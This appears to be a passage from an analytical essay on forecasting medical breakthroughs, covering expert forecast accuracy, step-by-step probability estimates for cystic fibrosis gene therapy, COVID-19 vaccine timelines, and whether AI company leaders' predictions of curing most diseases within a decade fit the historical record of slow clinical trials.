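|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The investigators had some ability to predict whether their treatments would work. Given one trial that succeeded and one that didn't, the successful one had the higher forecast about three times in four. But they were much too optimistic about dates, and an investigator who expected to finish on time was hardly more likely to do so than one who didn't. Only one in six of those invited took part, so other investigators may be better or worse at forecasting.

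Specialists have also done poorly on other people's trials. For *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), 71 neurologists forecast the results of one trial each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease. Only 18% of them did better than a formula that took no view. The specialists also gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the result, and these did so for only 44% of them. Cancer researchers did even worse when asked whether five laboratory studies would give the same results if repeated. None did, and the researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, according to *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*

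Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) report the most encouraging result in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. They collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 cancer specialists about 25 trials. The specialists scored 0.21 to 0.22, a little better than always saying 50%, and practice with feedback did not improve their scores. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five of their group's studies in *Predicting clinical trial results* and concluded that one expert's forecast is often uninformative, but that forecasts often contain some useful information, especially when averaged.

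Computer models that adjust for features of a trial have beaten base rates alone. One such model had better Brier scores in all three phases than always predicting the average success rate, according to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025). Its predictions were closer to the outcome than the average rate was in 79% of phase 1 trials, but in only 48% of phase 3 trials. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), three of four large language models beat the base rate on whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. The fourth did worse than the base rate because it gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for most trials. Whether a trial will be completed is much easier to forecast than whether a drug will succeed, and the outcomes may have been in the language models' training data.

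It is therefore reasonable to let the average view of several specialists slightly change an estimate of whether a treatment will work, but to give almost no weight to the dates they predict.

### Several steps in a row

Where no reference class fits well, a forecaster can divide the path to a treatment into steps. If a treatment has to pass five steps and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is

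0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

People tend to guess too high when they judge the whole path at once, because each step looks likely to succeed. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from early in the pandemic, gives failure rates of 30%, 69% and 42% in the three phases of trials, and 15% at approval. Multiplying the success rates gives about an 11% chance of passing all four steps.

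The time also adds up, so five steps of three years each take 15 years. If each step has an even chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 3%. Benjamin and colleagues found that only 13% of real trials closed on time, and at that rate three in a row would all do so about once in 400 attempts.

This method is easy to misuse because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and success at one step often makes the next more likely. For example, a drug that clearly helps patients in phase 2 will probably do well in phase 3. In the extreme case, if all five steps depend on the same unknown fact, the overall chance is 80% rather than 33%.

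Multiplying also treats every failure as final, but researchers often try again. A second, independent attempt at each step would raise that step's chance of success from 80% to 96%, and the chance of passing all five to 82%. Several teams working at once have a similar effect. With 20 vaccines in development, each with an 11% chance, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time if their outcomes were independent.

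Gene therapy programmes seldom have independent chances of success. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States* assumed a 90% correlation between programmes because many use similar vectors. That assumption barely affected its cost estimates, but it can greatly affect the estimated chance of a treatment for one disease. In the cystic fibrosis trials of the 1990s, for example, every vector had to get past the same defences in the lung, so the trials' chances of success were not independent.

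A sceptic can also make any project look hopeless by dividing it into many steps and calling each one 80% likely to succeed. Ten such steps give a combined probability of 11%, and 20 give about 1%. A step belongs in the list only if similar projects have failed at it. If the combined probability is far below the success rate of similar projects, the forecaster has probably included steps that rarely cause trouble or underestimated the chance of passing each one.

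### Cystic fibrosis gene therapy as seen from 1989

A forecaster in September 1989 could not have used the 5% base rate, which appeared in 2003. The other precedents were mixed. Human insulin made by bacteria had gone from the laboratory to US approval in four years, between 1978 and 1982, but sickle-cell disease still had no approved drug 32 years after its cause became known in 1957. Insulin was the weaker comparison for cystic fibrosis, because doctors can inject insulin into the blood, whereas the discoverers of the cystic fibrosis gene had already inferred that its protein sits in a membrane. Gene therapy had almost no record. The two patients Martin Cline treated in 1980 had not benefited. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) dates the first approved trial to 1989, but that trial used an added gene only to track cells in cancer patients.

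The forecaster would therefore have had to estimate the steps. The percentages below are guesses, based only on what researchers knew in 1989.

| Step | What researchers knew in 1989 | Chance if earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy gene corrects patients' cells in a dish | One gene causes the disease, and one healthy copy is enough | 90% |
| A vector gets the gene into enough cells in a living lung | Nobody had done this, or knew which cells needed the gene | 40% |
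| The effect lasts, or doctors can safely repeat the dose | Added genes had stopped working in mice, and the immune system attacks viruses | 40% |
| Patients breathe better in a controlled trial | Many already had permanent lung damage | 60% |
| Regulators approve the treatment | They had never approved a gene therapy | 80% |

The product is 7%. For a deadline at the end of 1999, the forecaster also had to estimate the chance that a success would come in time. Ten years left little room for delay, since no trial could begin until a working vector existed, and three phases of trials normally take years. With a one-in-four chance of being on time, the estimate falls to about 2%. A more hopeful forecaster who gave the two delivery steps 70% each would have reached 21% before accounting for the deadline and 5% after.

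The chance of eventual success was higher than 7%, because a failed vector could be replaced. Three independent attempts at each of the two delivery steps would raise it to 27%, but that is probably too high because the actual attempts were not independent.

A family in 1989 would have welcomed any kind of treatment. If the chance of eventually working was 25% for drugs and 10% for delivering the protein itself, the chance that at least one of these or gene therapy would work was about half. These figures are also guesses, but they show that doubts about gene therapy were no reason to give up hope of a treatment.

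The first step succeeded in September 1990, which prompted Robert Beall's forecast of "a few years". In the calculation, that success raises the step's probability from 90% to 100% and the overall chance from 6.9% to 7.7%. The experiment was excellent, but most people already expected it to work, and the difficult steps were still ahead. The vectors of the 1990s failed at those steps, and the 1999 deadline passed without an approved gene therapy.

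One failure can't prove that the cautious estimate was right. A forecaster who gave gene therapy a 2% chance of success by 1999 gave failure a 98% chance, and one who said 20% gave failure an 80% chance, so the outcome supports the first over the second by a ratio of only 1.2. Against a forecaster who said 70%, the ratio is 3.3. Hindsight also affects the calculation, because anyone choosing the percentages now knows which steps failed. But even the hopeful version gave only a 5% chance by 1999, so the conclusion about the date doesn't depend much on those choices.

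### The COVID-19 vaccine: when the base rate was wrong

In 2020, forecasters who relied on past experience made the opposite mistake. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* predicted that a COVID-19 vaccine would take 4 to 28 years and cited a *New York Times* estimate of 2036. Regulators approved the first vaccines within 326 days of the virus's genetic sequence being published.

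Most people who made careful forecasts expected a Covid-19 vaccine much sooner than 2036, but many were still too pessimistic. Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of people with strong records, gave a 9% chance of a widely available US vaccine by the end of March 2021, according to *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2020). In *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020), 28 vaccine specialists with a median of 25 years' experience gave their best, earliest and latest estimates of when a vaccine would arrive. *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) lists the averages. McAndrew and colleagues combined the forecasts of 10 experts and 11 successful amateur forecasters. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) presents a model built from interviews with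 experts.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Good Judgment | 9% chance that the US would distribute doses for 25 million people by 31 March 2021 | It did so by early February 2021 |
| June 2020 | 28 vaccine specialists | First large trial reports in March 2021, or December 2020 at the soonest | November 2020 |
| June 2020 | 28 vaccine specialists | The North American public can get a vaccine in September or October 2021, or June at the soonest | All US adults were eligible in April 2021 |
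| June 2020 | 21 experts and amateurs | 12% chance of a vaccine at least 70% effective by 10 December 2020 | One was 95% effective by that date |
| October 2020 | McDonnell and colleagues | 50% chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021 | December 2020 |

The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit. Others were more optimistic. In a May 2020 survey of more than 1,000 virus researchers, most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, according to *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*.

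These forecasts all concerned the same few vaccines, so their errors count as little more than one mistake, and some were less wrong than they look. The 21 experts and amateurs expected the first approval in May 2021, five months after it actually happened, but their 80% range began in November 2020 and included the actual date. Forecasters also revised their estimates as results came in. By September the 21 had moved their date for emergency approval in the United States to January 2021. Good Judgment's forecasters had raised their estimated chance of wide distribution by the spring to 70%, and they reached 98% in December, according to UnHerd.

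The UnHerd writer, who had forecast a fast vaccine that August, suspected that the others had relied too much on peacetime timelines. Some reasons for optimism were visible by spring 2020. Most patients cleared the virus on their own, which suggested that a vaccine could train the immune system to do the same. Animal vaccines against other coronaviruses already existed. Governments were spending unprecedented sums, companies were overlapping the phases of their trials, and there were more vaccine candidates than for any previous disease.

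A forecaster should abandon a base rate when there is evidence that its causes no longer apply. Much of the usual delay in developing vaccines came from raising money and waiting for one phase to finish before starting the next. By mid-2020 anyone could check that governments and companies had removed much of that delay. Strong direct evidence can also justify abandoning a base rate. Once a large trial has shown that a vaccine is 95% effective, the failure rate of earlier vaccines hardly matters. It is not enough to claim that a new technology is different without identifying which past cause of failure or delay is gone.

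Forecasters can also give the base rate less weight without dropping it. In June 2020, someone might have thought the normal and emergency timetables were equally likely to apply, with almost no chance of a vaccine by December under the normal timetable and a 60% chance under the emergency one. The combined forecast would have been about 30%, well above the 12% that the 21 forecasters gave to a highly effective vaccine by that date.

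Beall's 1990 forecast would have failed this test because the main cause of delay, the difficulty of getting the gene into enough cells in a living lung, remained.

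## Does the record apply to predictions that AI will cure diseases?

In 1990 Robert Beall forecast a treatment for one disease within a few years, whereas some leaders of AI companies now forecast an end to most diseases within about a decade. The best known are Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Hassabis shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Amodei used to work in biology and neuroscience. They know the science, but their companies also benefit when people are optimistic about AI.

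### The forecasts and their conditions

In April 2025 Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that AI might shorten drug design from years to months or even weeks, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Asked whether AI could end disease, he said this was "within reach", maybe "within the next decade or so", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025).

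He has also made a much smaller forecast. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic hoped to start clinical trials of its cancer drugs by the end of the year. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its first drugs were still heading towards trials. No trial had begun by early December, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The company will probably miss its date.

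In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he still thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

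Later versions of the prediction have fewer conditions. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported that Amodei said in September 2026 that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026) adds his condition that researchers apply AI at every stage of their work. On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes both the video and a more careful letter in which Anthropic's founders wrote of "potentially curing" such diseases.

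The dates in these versions are roughly consistent, since powerful AI in 2027 would put the end of the period between 2032 and 2037. But an investor who saw only the quoted sentence would not know that the date depends on when powerful AI arrives. The claim about the diseases also became stronger. In the essay, Amodei expected that Alzheimer's would be prevented but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse, and he forecast only "improved treatment" for heart disease.

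Drug companies expect less. The chief executive of Novartis thinks AI will cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*.

| Forecast | Deadline | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2025: the end of disease may be within reach | About 2035 | No. A cure can be "within reach" while people are still ill |
| Hassabis, 2026: Isomorphic hopes to start clinical trials | End of 2026 | Yes, by whether a first patient has received a drug |
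| Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of progress | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Partly. He listed measurable results, but people may disagree about when the clock started |
| Amodei, September 2026: AI could help cure most diseases | 2031 to 2036 | No. "Could" cannot fail |
| Amodei, November 2026: four diseases become relics | November 2036 | Nearly. It needs a number for "relics" |
| Novartis, 2026: development takes 8 years, not 12 | About 2036 | Yes, once the company fixes the start and end events |

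Amodei wrote in the essay that AI could reduce both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, which suggests how large a decline he means by "relics". As support, he pointed out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, a pace he thinks would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. So even the full compression he predicts would not reach 95% unless AI speeds up progress by more than his central estimate.

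In August 2026, Amodei said that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026).

### What AI has sped up, and what still takes years

AI has made the biggest difference near the start of the path from gene to treatment. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins in a year, while researchers could spend years working out the shape of one. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together.

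AI can also suggest what a drug should act on. Generative AI picked the target of rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring, and designed the molecule. One of the lead investigators says nobody had previously linked that target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis. Mion reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may work as a new gene-editing mechanism. If it does, it could become a tool for treating many diseases.

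The gains in running trials are less certain. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review of how AI could help researchers recruit patients and decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. The reviewers warned that these tools need validation before anyone can trust the promised savings. AI already helps with paperwork. Anthropic's founders say it can cut the writing of a trial report "from months to minutes", and Pfizer uses it to summarise thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, says AI is "creeping into everything" the company does but "this isn't solved in a day".

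Recruiting and monitoring patients still takes years. Generate Biomedicines treated the first patient in its phase 3 asthma trials in January 2026 and expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. Each patient in the current rentosertib trial receives treatment for a year, and better software can't shorten that. A company must also manufacture the drug, satisfy regulators and build a sales force.

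MIT Technology Review puts the usual time in human testing at seven years. A drug that takes that long would have to enter trials by late 2029 to meet Amodei's deadline of November 2036. One that takes the median of ten years would have to be in trials already.

### The most advanced AI-designed drugs

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) follows drugs that companies discovered or designed with AI. None had full FDA approval by October 2026. The table shows the three furthest along as of 18 November.

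| Drug | What AI did | Stage | Result so far | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill | Machine learning and physics simulations assessed more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, about 320 patients | In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 ml in 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo | October 2029 |
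| GB-0895, an injection for severe asthma | Improved how tightly an antibody binds and how long it lasts | Two phase 3 trials, 786 patients each | None yet from phase 3 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib clearly works, but it is weak evidence about what AI can do. Its target was already known, and the research head of Nimbus, which discovered it, would not call it the first AI drug to win approval, since the compound dates from 2020. Getting from the compound to an FDA decision will also have taken about seven years.

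Rentosertib is a better test because AI helped identify its target and design the molecule. The early result is promising, but only some of the 71 patients took the top dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The Huntington's drug tominersen also looked good in a 46-patient trial before it failed in phase 3. Developers have already dropped one AI-designed drug in phase 1, and another failed an early phase 2 trial.

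*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, September 2026) objects that "rhetoric is no substitute for results". That is a fair description of clinical results so far, but the drugs now finishing trials reflect the AI of about 2020. They can't show how well drugs designed with 2026 models will do, which nobody will know for several years.

### The case for applying the record

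In 1990 researchers corrected the cystic fibrosis defect in cells in a dish, and some people took this to mean that the hardest part was over. Sceptics can argue that AI companies are making the same mistake when they treat finding protein structures and molecules as the hardest part. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still not help a patient if blocking that target does not stop the disease. For example, the Huntington's disease drug tominersen lowered levels of the huntingtin protein, but patients did not improve.

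The available data fit this concern. AI programmes at small companies have done better than others in phase 1 but not in phase 2, as one would expect if AI had so far improved molecules more than it had improved the understanding of disease. However, the comparison included few AI programmes.

Experienced companies still misjudge drugs late in development. Novartis's chief executive predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year for del-desiran, a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy. The drug missed its goal in a late-stage trial in autumn 2026, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. AI companies now simulate trials to predict such failures, but they will need real trials to show that the simulations are right.

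The length of human testing also limits how much time faster design can save. Suppose development takes 12 years, seven of them in human testing. If AI did the other five years of work in six months, development would still take 7.5 years, making it only 1.6 times as fast. The total is close to the Novartis forecast of eight years, but the speed-up is far short of Amodei's tenfold figure.

Amodei answers that better drugs will have faster trials. In a 2026 interview he suggested that trials might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She expects AI to design better drugs. But researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for the outcome, however good the drug is.

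Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Companies already have a good way to predict which drugs will work, but most have stayed out of the field because proving the benefit costs too much.

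Teslo also points out that AI needs data from people to predict what a drug will do in people. Those data come from trials, so slow trials hold back the AI too. She thinks regulators could help by letting small early trials start sooner, as Australia does, and by accepting more surrogate endpoints. But qualifying bone density as one for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was slow.

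Others reject Amodei's date outright. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Pharmaceutical executives have made the same objection about trials and approval, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

### The case against applying it

Finding a gene solved one problem, and knowing the gene was no more help with the later steps in 1999 than in 1989. AI may help with many steps, and it keeps improving. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often.

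His best evidence is that people missed some discoveries for years. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The history of gene discovery has similar gaps. Researchers identified *BRCA1* eleven years before they found that PARP blockers kill cells lacking the BRCA1 protein. The first sign that a drug might repair the protein made by the common cystic fibrosis mutation came six years before the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation looked for companies to develop one. More and better researchers might have shortened both delays.

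Other delays had little to do with a shortage of ideas. The French children developed leukaemia three to six years after gene therapy, and researchers had to wait to see whether progeria patients on lonafarnib lived longer. Amodei accepts that such limits exist, and his essay lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of living things, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow others. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one.

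He expects AI to get around some of these limits by doing many things at once. Even if each drug takes eight years, many more could be approved in 2036 if ten times as many enter trials in 2028. This is a good reply to the arithmetic about a single drug, but the trials would compete for the same patients, doctors and money, and AI does not directly change how few patients have a rare disease.

Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose 4% of untreated people have a fracture during a trial. Researchers would need about 9,600 people for a 90% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevents three in ten of those fractures, but only about 700 if it prevents nine in ten. Smaller trials are cheaper and quicker to fill, so very effective drugs could bring companies back to diseases like osteoporosis.

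But the researchers would still have to wait for the fractures to happen. A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If half of the 700 people took a drug that caused cancer in one patient in 3,000, roughly the rate of confirmed cases with Zolgensma, there would be about a 90% chance of no cases. Regulators could approve a very effective drug early and watch for harms afterwards, but patients would then bear more of the risk.

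Amodei's example of a fast trial is the COVID-19 vaccine trial. He thinks regulators should have approved the vaccine even sooner, and that about a year per drug, with a few tries, would be enough to transform medicine within a decade. But the vaccine was unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's can't get results that quickly unless researchers find an early measurement they can trust.

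The record of gene discovery is therefore most useful as a guide for diseases that take decades to develop, and least useful for those where a drug's effect shows quickly, such as psoriasis. Two of the four diseases in Amodei's video, Alzheimer's and heart disease, develop this slowly. AI could well produce important new treatments for all four by 2036. But a 95% fall in new cases of all four by then is very unlikely, even if powerful AI arrives next year, because it would require prevention on a huge scale as well as new drugs. It is still possible, because AI might find better early measurements, and regulators might change their rules.

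### Fast AI and slow cures

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is different from forecasting how soon patients will benefit. Many AI forecasts have been too cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports a limit of up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

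AI has also started to do things its own developers thought it could not yet do. In April 2025 Hassabis said AI still could not come up with a hypothesis nobody had thought of. Rentosertib's target already looked like an exception, and 17 months later Claude found the possible gene-editing mechanism.

Late cures are not evidence that AI progress will be slow. Gene therapy for cystic fibrosis would have missed its deadline in the 1990s whether AI was going to advance quickly or slowly in the 2020s, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Fast progress in AI also doesn't show that cures will arrive on time. The genome project finished early, and sequencing became cheap faster than Collins expected, but most of the treatments he forecast for common diseases came late or not at all.

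### Judging other technologies

In 1990, people had high hopes for both sequencing and gene therapy, but sequencing beat its schedule and gene therapy missed its dates. People could have judged the prospects of each better by asking how soon researchers could see whether a change had worked, and which obstacles nobody yet knew how to overcome, than by how excited people were.

The same comparison is possible for any new technology. Real projects would have time for fewer attempts than the table shows, because it includes only the time spent waiting for a result.

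| What people are trying to improve | Wait for a result | Attempts in ten years, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program | Minutes or hours | Thousands |
| A psoriasis drug | 16 weeks | About 32 |
| A drug for lung scarring | 1 year | 10 |
| An osteoporosis drug | 3 to 5 years | 2 or 3 |
| A drug that extends human life | Decades | None |

AI can try many ideas at once, but it can't use the result of one attempt to improve the next until that result arrives. Results arrive sooner in software than in ageing research, so a forecast of fast progress is much more believable for software, even if the same expert makes both forecasts with the same confidence.

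Even with fast feedback, other obstacles can keep a working technology from being used. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight, which he says were held back by regulation or misplaced fear. He thinks medicine is different because people generally get to use new drugs once they exist. That is too optimistic for the most expensive and demanding treatments, such as Casgevy, which has reached only a small share of Americans with sickle-cell disease.
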